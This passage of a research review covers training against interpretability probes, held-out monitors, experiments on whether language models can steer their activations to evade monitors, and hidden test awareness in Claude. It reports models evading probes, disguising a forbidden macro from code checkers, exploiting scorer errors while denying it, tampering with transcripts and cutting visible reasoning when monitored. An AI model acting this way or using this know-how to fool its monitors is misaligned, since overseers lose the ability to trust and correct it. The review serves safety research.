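The dispute sharpened in early 2026, when critics objected to Goodfire's interest in this kind of training. Some feared that Goodfire would sell the technique to the companies building the most advanced models. Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the follow-up on cheating, argued in reply that nobody yet knows how much damage such training does (*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, 2026).

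He points out that all training puts pressure on some imperfect measure of good behaviour. A model's internals might offer better measures of some things, such as whether it behaved well for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching. He also doubts that training will always break a probe, because training tends to find the easiest way for the model to succeed. The probe has to be very robust if defeating it is the only way to succeed, but if honest behaviour would also succeed, defeating the probe only has to be harder than behaving honestly.

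The programming experiments fit this argument fairly well, since easier problems reduced cheating. They give less support to another of Nanda's hopes. He had expected a probe score used only as a reward to be less worrying than a gradient through the probe, though he said he didn't know how much harder it would be to break. The later study showed that a reward can be enough to shift a model's representations. A commenter on his post had guessed that rewards would do more damage than gradients, because a gradient through one probe would mostly defeat that probe, while a reward might teach the model to evade many. None of these experiments compares rewards and gradients on the same task.

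### Why critics want a held-out monitor

Critics of training on internals reply that a developer needs at least one detector that it has never used in training. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and its activations. If the developer trains on activations and can no longer see the bad behaviour, it has no deeper source of evidence to check whether the behaviour is really gone.

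Suppose a model gives 100 deceptive answers in every 1,000, and a probe catches 90 of them. After the model is trained against the probe, the probe flags only 5. The model may now be almost always honest, or it may still be giving 100 deceptive answers, of which the probe misses 95. A held-out probe that still catches 90% of deception would flag about 5 answers in the first case and 90 in the second. If training had weakened the held-out probe as well, it might flag 5 in both cases and so fail to distinguish them.

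A held-out monitor therefore has to fail for different reasons from the one in training, and keeping it out of training doesn't ensure that. The follow-up on cheating found an example among language models that read the answers as text. The judge used in training became 43% less accurate on three runs. Three other judges, which had played no part in training, became 30% to 34% less accurate on the same answers. (Wong and colleagues say that weak judges or poor prompts may be to blame.)

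Nanda accepts that held-out detectors matter but thinks critics treat interpretability as if it were a single tool. If training broke a linear probe, a more complex probe or a probe for a different concept might still work. He also questions how much there is to lose at present, since he doesn't know of a lie detector he would trust. In the comments on his post, he says probes for misuse are the only important use of model internals so far.

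Nanda's critics worry less about research than about what companies will do with it. One commenter argues that companies will adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it teaches models to hide, and that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. If a probe penalty appeared to stop reward hacking, a company might use it without a reliable held-out check. Nanda answers that outside researchers could easily test for hiding. But he would also want critics to show either that the technique had fooled the tests without achieving its purpose, or that it had broken an important tool.

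### Retraining the probe as the model changes

Nanda is more worried about developers who keep replacing the probe, for example every 100 steps. Training against a fixed probe can shift the model's representation to somewhere that probe misses but a new one could find it. If the developer then trains a new probe and continues training the model against it, the representation has to shift again to avoid detection. Nanda fears this would eventually select for models whose thoughts no probe can read.

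*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares the danger to natural selection. Training removes the bad behaviour that the tools detect, further training creates new bad behaviour, and over many rounds the behaviour that survives is the kind the tools miss. The post distinguishes this from training on the tools once. It also proposes that companies run their safety tests on the model as it was before such training, and make that version as widely available as the new one.

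Another commenter on Nanda's post doubts that retraining the probe makes matters worse. The commenter argues that if a new probe could still detect the representation after the model moved it once, a new probe will probably be able to detect it after the next move too. The evidence is thin but favors this view. In the earlier experiment on harmful answers, updating the probe worked better than keeping it fixed and did not make the model harder to probe. However, Nanda's prediction is about what happens under much more pressure than that experiment applied.

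How freely a model can change a representation to evade a probe may depend on what it uses the representation for. A model that must decide whether to retract a claim needs some internal estimate of whether the claim is true. Scrambling that estimate would lower its reward, which gives a probe that reads the estimate some protection against evasion. That protection is absent when the probe reads a feature the model can do without. On this view, anyone who wants to train on a probe should first explain why disguising the feature would be harder for the model than giving up the bad behaviour.

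### A conditional defence

Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Mowshowitz that the straightforward version of this training is almost certainly a bad idea for language models. He defends a different design, modelled on the brain. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. Byrnes takes this to mean that the brain's reward system responds to what a person believes, much as a model's reward might depend on a probe's score.

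He argues that the brain can do this because it learns beliefs and desires separately. It updates beliefs to predict the world better, and desires in response to reward. If a tool reads the beliefs and its output affects only the desires, no gradient pushes the beliefs to become unreadable. Language models don't learn beliefs and desires separately.

Byrnes later added a correction saying that if a system happens to form a deceptive plan that doesn't set off the alarm, the reward would make the system more likely to repeat the plan, even though the reward didn't create it. The reward could also improve a half-formed plan step by step.

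Running the probe on a frozen copy of the language model gives some protection against evasion, because the reward can't change the copy's weights. Even so, some of Cundy and Gleave's models learned to tell lies that their frozen probe missed. Prasad and colleagues also ran probes on a frozen copy, but with a reward that the model could earn by admitting mistakes, and they found no sign of evasion.

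One of Byrnes's readers suggests approximating the division between beliefs and desires with gradient routing, a method that limits which weights a training signal can change. For Byrnes's defence to be relevant to language models, someone would have to show that they have separate weights for desires, and that using the reward to train only those weights leaves the probed representations intact without making the model much less capable.

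### What evidence could settle

The two sides disagree partly about facts that experiments could settle. Mowshowitz expects training on a tool to destroy its value quickly, while Nanda expects some tools to stay useful, especially if the probe stays fixed and the model has an honest way to succeed. A fair test would use deception that isn't obvious from the text, with an independent record of the truth. Researchers would train one model with a probe penalty and another without, then try several kinds of held-out monitor on the lies each model still tells.

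If the held-out monitors caught those lies equally well in both models, Mowshowitz's prediction would look too strong, at least for that amount of training. If linear probes, complex probes and probes for related concepts all failed on the penalised model, Nanda could no longer rely on one tool still working when another fails. Running the test with a regularly retrained probe would show whether he is right to worry most about that method.

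They also disagree about how to act before the answer is known, which depends on how much a working monitor is worth. Nanda doubts present tools, so the possible loss seems small to him. It would seem larger if a held-out probe exposed serious deception that tests of behaviour had missed, because developers would then have a valuable monitor to protect. His critics could accept more use of probes in training if companies first had to show that a monitor kept out of training still worked. They would have less reason to accept it if a company adopted the technique because nobody had yet proved it harmful.

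## Neurofeedback experiments: can a model control its own activations?

To hide from an activation monitor, a misaligned model would have to change what it computes during a conversation. Several research groups have tested whether models can do this on request. They used neurofeedback, a method from neuroscience in which people learn to change their own brain activity by watching a score computed from it.

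### Neurofeedback in people

In a neurofeedback experiment, a scanner or electrodes measure a person's brain activity, and a computer turns the measurements into a single number. The person sees the number and tries to change it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called decoded neurofeedback. A person looks at a picture of a face beside a circle and tries to make the circle as large as possible, without knowing what determines its size. A classifier estimates from the person's brain activity how much they like the face, and a higher estimate makes the circle larger. Over many trials, people learn to produce the activity that enlarges the circle, and afterwards they may find neutral faces more attractive. The face stays the same throughout, so any lasting change in the estimate must come from the person.

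Some experiments let people choose a deliberate strategy. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who sees a fear score while looking at frightening pictures of spiders, and tries to lower the score by imagining lovely spiders. People and animals have also learned to control single neurons, but they usually practise for hours or days, which is long enough for connections in the brain to change. The closest equivalent in a language model would be training. The experiments below all leave the weights unchanged, so the model can learn only from the conversation.

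### Learning from labelled sentences

Ji-An and colleagues adapted the method to models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They used short first-person descriptions of good and bad behaviour. For each description, they averaged the model's activations over the tokens, measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction, and turned the result into a label of 0 or 1. Some directions came from probes for morality. Others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them from sentence to sentence.

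The model then saw as many as 256 sentences with their labels, and an instruction to imitate one of the labels. In one version of the task, it wrote a new sentence. In the other, the researchers supplied a random sentence as the model's reply and recorded the activations as the model processed it. They measured control as

d = (mean score when imitating 1 − mean score when imitating 0) / standard deviation

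Models succeeded to some degree in both versions, but the effect was much smaller when the researchers supplied the sentence. Control was strongest along the morality direction and weaker along principal components that account for little of the variation. Control also tended to be stronger in later layers and larger models. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can control a small part of their internal activity, and warned that this could let them deceive monitors.

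### Choosing text and processing it differently

A model could change such a score in two ways. Suppose again that activations have two numbers and the probe uses only the first. A sentence about robbing a neighbour produces (1, 1), and one about helping a neighbour produces (3, 1). The model can raise its score from 1 to 3 by writing about helping instead of robbing. Anyone who had read the labelled examples could do the same without access to the model's activations. The model might also keep the sentence about robbery but process it in a way that produces (1.2, 1). This is possible in principle because the activation at each token also depends on everything earlier in the conversation.

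Aoki and colleagues argue that Ji-An and colleagues' results could come entirely from the model's choice of text. They base their objection on privileged access. You can tell that you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from what you do or say. Similarly, a model has privileged access to a quantity if its activations encode that quantity but nobody could reliably infer it from the model's input and output texts. The labels in the earlier study don't meet this definition, because a reader can see from the examples that one label goes with kind behaviour.

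Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, support the objection with evidence from a related task, in which models predicted the labels of new sentences. Classifiers that used only the words' representations from before the model's first layer predicted labels derived from the first principal component at least as well as the models did. They also trained a morality probe on randomly shuffled labels, so that its direction no longer corresponded to anything meaningful in the text. The models predicted that probe's labels little better than if they had always guessed the more common label. Singh and colleagues argue that the results on controlling activations have the same weakness, since it is already known that models can control what they write.

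Supplying the sentence prevents the model from choosing the text, but it may not fully solve this problem. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, and Aoki and colleagues both point out that a model asked to imitate a label may already be preparing a sentence of its own. Its plan for a kind sentence could affect the activations while it processes the researchers' unkind one. That would not show that the model knows anything about its activations, but it would matter to a developer because the score would have changed while the text stayed the same.

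### Thinking of one thing while writing another

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested control without feedback. He asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations matched a direction for that word. All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. When the prompt only mentioned the word, for example by stating that the thing does or doesn't exist, the difference was much smaller or absent.

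Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on 25 open models with between 4 billion and 744 billion parameters. They used 50 sentences and ten concepts, and included prompts with no instruction about the concept as a baseline. They measured each change in standard deviations of the baseline signal:

change = (mean signal with instruction − mean signal without it) / standard deviation without it

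The table gives results for five of the models, each at the layer where the average effect was largest.

| Model | Rise after "think about" | Fall below baseline after "do not think about" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.55 | −0.03 |
| GLM 5.2 744B | 7.11 | −0.13 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.83 | 0.15 |

Most models could greatly strengthen a concept's signal but could hardly push it below the baseline. Telling a model not to think about bread mostly returned the signal to its level when bread wasn't mentioned. Choosing the best layer also makes small falls look slightly larger. Gemma 4 31B was the clearest exception to this pattern of weak suppression.

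Larger models were not generally better at controlling their activations. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest, had the highest overall score, and newer models scored lower than older ones in most families. Most models could also adjust the strength of a concept on a scale from 1 to 4, but none could restrict the change to a particular layer. As far as Kowalski and colleagues know, nobody had trained the models to do this. In two Olmo models whose training they could follow, control increased during ordinary training and then levelled off.

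The ability extends beyond copying. When instructed to, Gemma 3 27B could represent a concept in its activations while factoring polynomials, and the instruction didn't reduce its accuracy. The effect on its activations weakened as the problems became harder, and on the hardest ones it was no longer clearly above zero.

Monitors that detected a concept when the model was told to think about it mostly missed it when the model was told not to. This is limited evidence of hiding, because a bread detector should give a low score if a model copies a sentence about a crowded bus and isn't thinking about bread. A lie is different because the text itself can raise the monitor's score. To hide the lie, the model would have to push the score below the level the text normally produces, and most of these models showed little ability to do that.

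The instruction also named the concept, so the model did not have to discover which part of its activations to change. In decoded neurofeedback, people have to work out from the score how to change their brain activity.

### A fixed sentence with an unexplained score

Aoki and colleagues tried to reproduce that feature of the human experiments. They asked a model to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns and gave it a score from 0 to 100 after each one. The model had to maximise the score without being told how. The score came from a probe for positive sentiment, moral acceptability or truth.

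The sentiment score was either 100p or 100 − 100p, rounded, where p is the probability that the probe gives to "positive". A model that could control its activations should increase p under the first rule and reduce it under the second. Other sessions used random scores for comparison. For sentiment probes at the middle layer, p increased over the session in all three conditions, even though the second rule rewarded a decrease. Someone who tested only the first rule could have mistaken this rise for control.

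The researchers compared the two rules for four models, three kinds of probe and five layers. For each combination, they checked both the probe's output and the model's own answer when asked whether the sentence was, for example, positive or negative. They found a statistically significant difference in the expected direction in 24 of the 60 comparisons of probe outputs and 21 of the 60 comparisons of answers, or 45 of 120 in total. All the effects were smaller than 0.5 on standard measures of effect size, which Aoki and colleagues count as small.

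Some of the other scores moved clearly in the wrong direction. The tests checked only for a difference in the expected direction, so such a move gives a p-value close to 1. At least 11 of the 60 comparisons of probe outputs had a p-value of 0.99 or more, while chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. The feedback seems to have affected the activations, but often in the opposite direction from the one the model was told to produce.

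More than half of the significant results came from the sentiment probes. One possible explanation is that reading the scores changes the activations without the model controlling them. If the score rises with positivity, a model whose activations happen to become more positive will receive a series of high scores, and reading those might make its activations a little more positive. Under the opposite rule, the same shift toward positivity would produce low scores. Comparing the two rules can't distinguish this effect from a successful attempt to raise the score.

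Telling the models that the score came from a probe on their activations did not help. When they were told this in a repeat of the experiment, 38 of the 120 comparisons were significant.

### Why a second model writes the sentences

Aoki and colleagues showed that choosing text might explain the earlier results, but did not measure how much it contributed. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, October 2026) separated the model that writes the sentences, called the writer, from the model whose activations produce the score, called the subject.

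The study used 42 different scores, which the researchers call readouts. Six came from probes for sentiment, morality and truth. The researchers designed the others to be hard to guess from the text. Some measured activations along randomly chosen directions, and some measured how sharply the activations changed direction from one token to the next. For a readout based on a direction v, the formula was

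readout = average over tokens of cos(h − μ, v)

where h is the activation at a token and μ is the average activation over 20,000 ordinary sentences. The researchers then rescaled each readout so that the median sentence in a reference set scored 50 and the middle 98% of those sentences covered a range of 100 points.

In the first experiment, the writer produced a sentence of 10 to 20 words, the subject processed it, and the writer saw the resulting score. The writer had 20 turns to make the score as high or as low as possible. In one session where the goal was a high score, Qwen3.5-27B started from a supplied sentence that scored 61. It then wrote a sentence about an ancient library, which scored 78, and one about a glowing artifact, which scored 21.

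Five models took each role in every combination, including writing for themselves. If access to its own activations helps a model choose sentences, it should do better on its own scores than an equally skilled outsider. But writers differ in skill, and some subjects' scores are easier to change than others'. Baldelli and colleagues therefore described the effect of an outside writer as

effect ≈ average effect + writer's skill + subject's susceptibility

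They estimated these quantities from the 20 pairings of different models and used them to predict how well each model should do when writing for itself. Suppose that outside writers move scores by 6 points on average, that one model is 10 points better than average as a writer, and that its own scores are 3 points easier to move than average. This model should then move its own scores by 6 + 10 + 3 = 19 points. Only a higher result would suggest that it benefits from access to its own activations.

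Relative to sessions with random scores, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points in the requested direction by turn 20, and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. The other three models stayed within one point of zero. No model did significantly better on itself than the formula predicted, and Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts. The researchers had tried to hide the link between text and score, but a model that writes well could evidently learn it from the conversation.

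A subject might still change how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it. Comparing writers can't detect this, because the formula would include it in susceptibility. But the subject processed the whole conversation, including the goal and the earlier scores, so this ability should also have changed the scores when a poor writer produced the sentences. Gemma's and Qwen's scores did not change when Mistral-Small-3.2-24B or OLMo-3.1-32B wrote. The choice of sentences therefore probably explains most of the 24 points. The experiment could have missed a small advantage from a model's access to its own activations, because it tested only five models and only two could do the task.

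### Fixed text and random scores

Baldelli and colleagues looked for small changes in processing by supplying the model's replies instead of letting it choose the text. They used the same sentence as the reply for 30 turns, gave a score after each turn, and asked the model to raise or lower the score. They tested ten models with 40 sentences.

The score can still change for reasons unrelated to control. The conversation gets longer, and the instruction to aim high or low may itself affect the activations. The researchers therefore repeated each session with random numbers from 0 to 100 in place of the real scores. These sessions had the same instruction, the same sentence and the same number of turns, but the numbers carried no information about the activations. The measure of control was

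control = (real − random, when aiming high) − (real − random, when aiming low)

Suppose a sentence starts at 50. When the model aims high, the sentence ends at 58 with real scores and 56 with random ones. When the model aims low, it ends at 53 with real scores and 52 with random ones. The measure of control is then (58 − 56) − (53 − 52) = 1. The rise from 50 to 58 and the gap between 58 and 53 both overstate the model's control, because most of the change would have happened without any information about the activations.

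This design also addresses the possibility that reading high scores itself changes the activations. Baldelli and colleagues kept the scoring rule fixed and changed the goal, whereas Aoki and colleagues changed the rule and always asked for a high score. If real scores affect the activations in the same way under both goals, subtracting one goal's results from the other's removes that effect.

Three of the ten models showed control. The effect was largest in Qwen3.5-27B, at 1.8 points by turn 30. Qwen3.6-27B reached 1.1 points and Gemma-4-31B only 0.4, and the other seven were all within 0.2 points of zero. The effect appeared within a few turns and lasted in the two Qwen models, while Gemma's appeared only near the end. Most of the effect occurred two-thirds of the way through the models' layers, and hardly any occurred a third of the way through.

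The contrast with free writing is greater than the figures of 24 and 1.8 points suggest, because the first is a shift in one direction and the second is the combined effect of aiming high and aiming low. Halving the combined effect gives about 0.9 points for Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 11 when it could choose the text. For Gemma, the figures are 0.2 points with fixed text and 24 when it could choose. Gemma was the best of the three models at finding sentences that scored well but the weakest at changing how it processed a fixed sentence, so these appear to be separate abilities.

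The results fit reasonably well with those of Aoki and colleagues, who also found small effects that varied between models. The only model in both studies, Qwen3-32B, had few significant results in the earlier one and showed no control in the later one. Baldelli and colleagues have stronger evidence that the effect is real in some models, because it remains after averaging over 42 readouts and two sets of instructions. Their main remaining doubt is about the random scores, which fluctuate more than real ones. If models respond to erratic scores differently when aiming for high scores than when aiming for low ones, the subtraction would not remove that difference. The researchers also don't know how the scores in the conversation affect the processing of the sentence.

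### Raising and lowering a safety monitor's score

The 42 readouts were mostly arbitrary, so Baldelli and colleagues repeated the fixed-sentence experiment with probes that a developer might use. They trained probes to detect falsehood, deception, negative sentiment, negative emotion, immoral actions and formal style, and tested eight models. All the sentences scored at least 40 out of 100 at the start. In one deception scenario, the model plays a pet shop salesperson, and the fixed reply is that an unhealthy breed of dog lives unusually long.

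Only Qwen3.5-27B showed control in the requested direction, by about one point from turn 6 to turn 20, and only when the instructions did not explain the score. Real feedback raised its scores whether it was told to raise or lower them, but the increase was larger when it was told to raise them. No model learned to lower the monitors' scores on average. For three models, the measure of control was negative by up to one point, mainly because scores rose when the models were told what the monitor detected and asked to lower its score.

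When the researchers then let the models reason before each fixed reply, the results became much noisier. Qwen3.5-27B had a positive effect of up to 5 points in turns 2 to 5, but a negative one from turn 7 on. No model had a lasting average effect in the requested direction. Qwen3.5-27B did show a lasting effect on the falsehood monitor when the instructions did not explain the score. But eight models, six monitors, two sets of instructions, and tests with and without reasoning make 192 combinations, and a few could look convincing by chance. Baldelli and colleagues therefore place little weight on results for single monitors.

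Kowalski and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they gave models direct instructions. Models could strengthen a representation much more easily than suppress one, and hiding from a monitor usually requires suppression. The evidence is less reassuring for deception than for the other properties, because the deception monitors had AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.82. A model's failure to lower such a monitor's score doesn't show how it would do against a better one.

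Monitor scores on the same sentence also drifted by tens of points during a session, far more than any control effect, whether the feedback was real or random. Repeating one sentence 20 times is unusual, but a provider that sets a threshold on short conversations should check that it still works in long ones, because a score could fall below the threshold without the model trying to lower it.

### Larger models, longer practice and a reason to hide

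Baldelli and colleagues tested open models with 9 billion to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the most capable models in use. Ji-An and colleagues found more control in larger models, but Kowalski and colleagues did not. In the fixed-sentence test, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no effect, while the newer Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B showed one. That could be an early sign of a trend among newer models, but Qwen3.5-9B, which is also newer but smaller, showed no effect.

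The models also had little practice. They had thirty or fifty turns in one conversation, while humans train for hours or days, and a model starts the next conversation with the same weights. Fine-tuning can teach models to evade monitors, so a model that fails to learn within a conversation might still learn through training.

The models in these experiments had no reason to control their activations except an instruction, and some resisted it. In a preliminary test of six models with reasoning, another model judged them willing to do the task in 86% of cases. A misaligned model might not want to hide its activations, but if it did, it would have its own reason and might try harder. However, it usually wouldn't get a score after every reply and would have to guess what the monitor was looking for, so in that respect the experiments made control easier than it would be in practice.

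Fixing the text also stops a model from rewording a lie, although a real model can often tell the same lie in several ways, some of which may score lower. In Cundy and Gleave's training experiment, models learned to tell lies that a frozen probe missed, and they could do so only by changing the text. Ji-An and colleagues likewise expect control in practice to be closer to their free-writing task than to their task with supplied sentences. Yet when Baldelli and colleagues let models write freely, the models could write any sentence of the right length, so they never had to keep a lie intact while changing its score. A more realistic test would let a model reword a lie after seeing each score, and have an independent judge check that every version was still deceptive.

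## Unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6: would a misaligned model hide?

The neurofeedback experiments tested whether models can change their activations on request, not whether they would do so for their own reasons. The closest real case so far comes from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which found signs that the model often recognised a test without mentioning it.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* summarises an earlier study of this by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed test awareness from the models' written reasoning, and less common when they added it. Auditors who read only the text would miss any awareness that the model does not state.

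### Turning activations into text

A probe answers one question that its builders chose in advance. The tool Anthropic used in its audit, a natural language autoencoder, gives an open-ended description instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

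loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The researchers measure success as

variance explained = 1 − loss / (loss from always guessing the average activation)

In the earlier two-number example, deceptive answers were at (3, 1) and honest ones at (1, 1). If the two are equally common, the average is (2, 1), and guessing that average every time gives a loss of 1. If the reconstructor returns (2.5, 1) for deceptive answers and (1.5, 1) for honest ones, the loss is 0.25 and the variance explained is 0.75.

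An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries of text passages written by Claude Opus 4.5. This typically brought the fraction of variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to mean what they appear to mean, so the two models could have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

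Another experiment tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects behaviour. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. Odd answers became more common, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. But the behaviour was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

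### Tests that Claude recognised but did not mention

To measure test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used seven evaluations of alignment and nine of capability. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript, generated a description for each token, and had another model judge whether the description referred to a test. A single such description was enough for the transcript to count as aware. (Awareness here means that the activations seem to carry the information, and implies nothing about consciousness.)

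By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. It mentioned one in more than 5% of transcripts in only one evaluation, where it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports measured awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% from ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

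The 5% line is rough. If the method checks 50 tokens per transcript and falsely detects awareness at one token in a thousand, it will flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The researchers took the line from real coding sessions, where the method flagged two of 50 transcripts, both about designing evaluations. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. A result just above 5% therefore means little, but 26% is hard to dismiss as noise.

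The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found awareness less often than the model stated it. One reason is that it samples only 50 tokens from a reply that runs to thousands. But the descriptions did not mention a test even at tokens right next to the model's statement.

Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether their measure of test awareness changed when the belief should have. They rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, for example by turning a formal chemistry problem into a casual question from someone in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations they rewrote, though several of the differences were within the noise. This is limited support for the measure, because a tool that only recognised the style of exam questions would give the same result.

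They also added or subtracted a direction for "this is a test" in the model's activations. On all six evaluations, measured awareness rose when they added it and fell when they subtracted it. This is partly circular, since the tool detected what the researchers had put there. More convincingly, on the three evaluations where the model normally showed some awareness, subtracting the direction also made it mention tests less often in its text. The researchers conclude that their measure is useful for comparing conditions, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

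The descriptions contain many errors. The Decoder reports that claims about general topics are correct about 64% of the time, while specific quotes or numbers are correct only 24% of the time. Those figures come from claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check against the text itself. Claims about what the model is thinking might be more or less accurate. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across several tokens and try to confirm them by other methods.

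The tool also takes too much compute for routine monitoring. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. It reads one layer at a time, and the choice of layer matters. Some information might also be hard to put into words. For example, a model with a backdoor might be unable to describe its trigger even though another tool could detect it.

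### A gap between text and activations

The audit found test awareness in Opus 4.6's activations that the model had left out of its text. Activation monitors are supposed to reveal this kind of difference between what a model writes and what it computes. If Opus 4.6 had also hidden its test awareness in its activations, the descriptions of its activations would not have shown it.

Claude's silence about being tested may not have been deliberate either. A student who recognises an old exam question can answer it without saying so. To show that Claude withheld its awareness, someone would need evidence that the model had a reason to mention it and avoided doing so.

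Claude Mythos Preview provided a clearer case of deception. During training, it was told to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. In the descriptions of its activations, this was a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", but its written reasoning didn't mention a checker. The model seems to have been deceptive, but its target was a program that would read the code, and its activations revealed the trick.

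In another of Anthropic's tests, the researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to deny doing so. An AI investigator with the autoencoder identified this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. With other tools it succeeded less than 3% of the time. The model's activations therefore sometimes revealed a motive that it had learned to hide in conversation. The many failures don't suggest that it was also hiding the motive in its activations. Nobody had trained it to conceal anything from an autoencoder, yet one trained on a later layer did not turn up the motive at all.

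These examples can't show how common concealment in activations is, because the method detects only what it can read. In six of the 16 evaluations, the tool found awareness in at most 5% of transcripts. The model may not have recognised those tests, or the tool may have missed the signs.

### What hiding on purpose would require

To hide strategically from an activation monitor, a model would need a goal worth hiding and some knowledge that people monitor activations. It would also need enough control over its activations to lower the monitor's score while still pursuing the goal, and either feedback about whether this worked or some influence over its training.

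There is evidence for the goal, at least in a limited form. In July 2026, AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and helped investigate, found that the agents researched how to "spoof, edit, or delete their own transcripts" because they thought a scorer would read them (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful alterations, all small.

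These agents tampered with the record to influence how someone would score them. This doesn't show that they had an aim they would pursue across conversations. A model without such an aim could still have a motive to hide one act of cheating, but it would have less reason to prepare for monitors it might meet later.

A model could also know that activation monitors exist, because Google and Anthropic have published papers about theirs and models learn from large amounts of public text. But knowing that a monitor exists is much less useful than knowing which direction it reads. The Hugging Face agents expected someone to read their transcripts and tried to alter them. According to Henry, the published investigations don't mention anyone reading the model's activations, so the incident provides no evidence about whether the agents could have hidden from an activation monitor.

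Some models adapt when they know that a monitor reads their text. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* describes OpenAI's tests of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. When researchers told Astra that they were monitoring its written reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less of it. Some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning at all. A model can respond to a text monitor by writing less, but it can't stop producing activations in the same way, because it needs them to produce its next word.

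Control is the least well supported of the requirements, since models in the fixed-sentence experiments generally failed to lower the scores of safety monitors.

Control over written reasoning has grown much faster. In March 2026, an OpenAI-led study found that 13 models could follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases, according to Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. In the later OpenAI tests, which compared reasoning of similar length, GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. But models practise following instructions about what they write throughout training, and few instructions ask them to compute the same answer with different activations. Better control of text is therefore only weak evidence of better control of activations.

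A model in use normally gets no feedback from an activation monitor. During training, a reward that includes the monitor's score can produce concealment even if the model doesn't plan it. The model's own strategy would matter only if the model could influence what training reinforces, perhaps by behaving well whenever it thinks it is in training. Taylor and colleagues point out that the abilities a model uses to recognise and game a test would also help it game training in this way.

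Models can also influence later models by writing their training data. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. This finding doesn't show that any model used such data to pass on an aim or a way of hiding.

Some of these requirements can partly replace each other. A model that received the monitor's score after every reply could learn by trial and error which changes worked, even if it started with no information about what the monitor read. A model that had the exact direction might not need the scores. But neither would help a model that could not change its activations while keeping the behaviour the monitor was meant to detect. So far, there is much better evidence that models are at least occasionally inclined to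 influence their monitors than that they could hide from one that reads activations.

### A monitor the model never sees

A developer could train a probe after the model is finished, keep it secret, and never use its score to train or select models. There is a good argument that the model couldn't hide from this probe on purpose, because training never rewarded a low score on it and nothing during a conversation reveals the score to the model.

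Guessing which way to change the activations wouldn't help much. If activations have 4,096 numbers, a change in a random direction typically has only about 1/√4096, or 1.6%, of its length along the direction the probe reads. Half of these changes would raise the probe's score instead of lowering it. A change large enough to get past the probe by luck would probably disrupt the model's answer.

The model also needs some of the information that the probe detects. To keep a lie consistent, it may have to represent both the truth and what it has claimed. The developer can look for that information with tools the model has never encountered, and can replay an old transcript through the same model to examine its activations with a tool built after the transcript was written.

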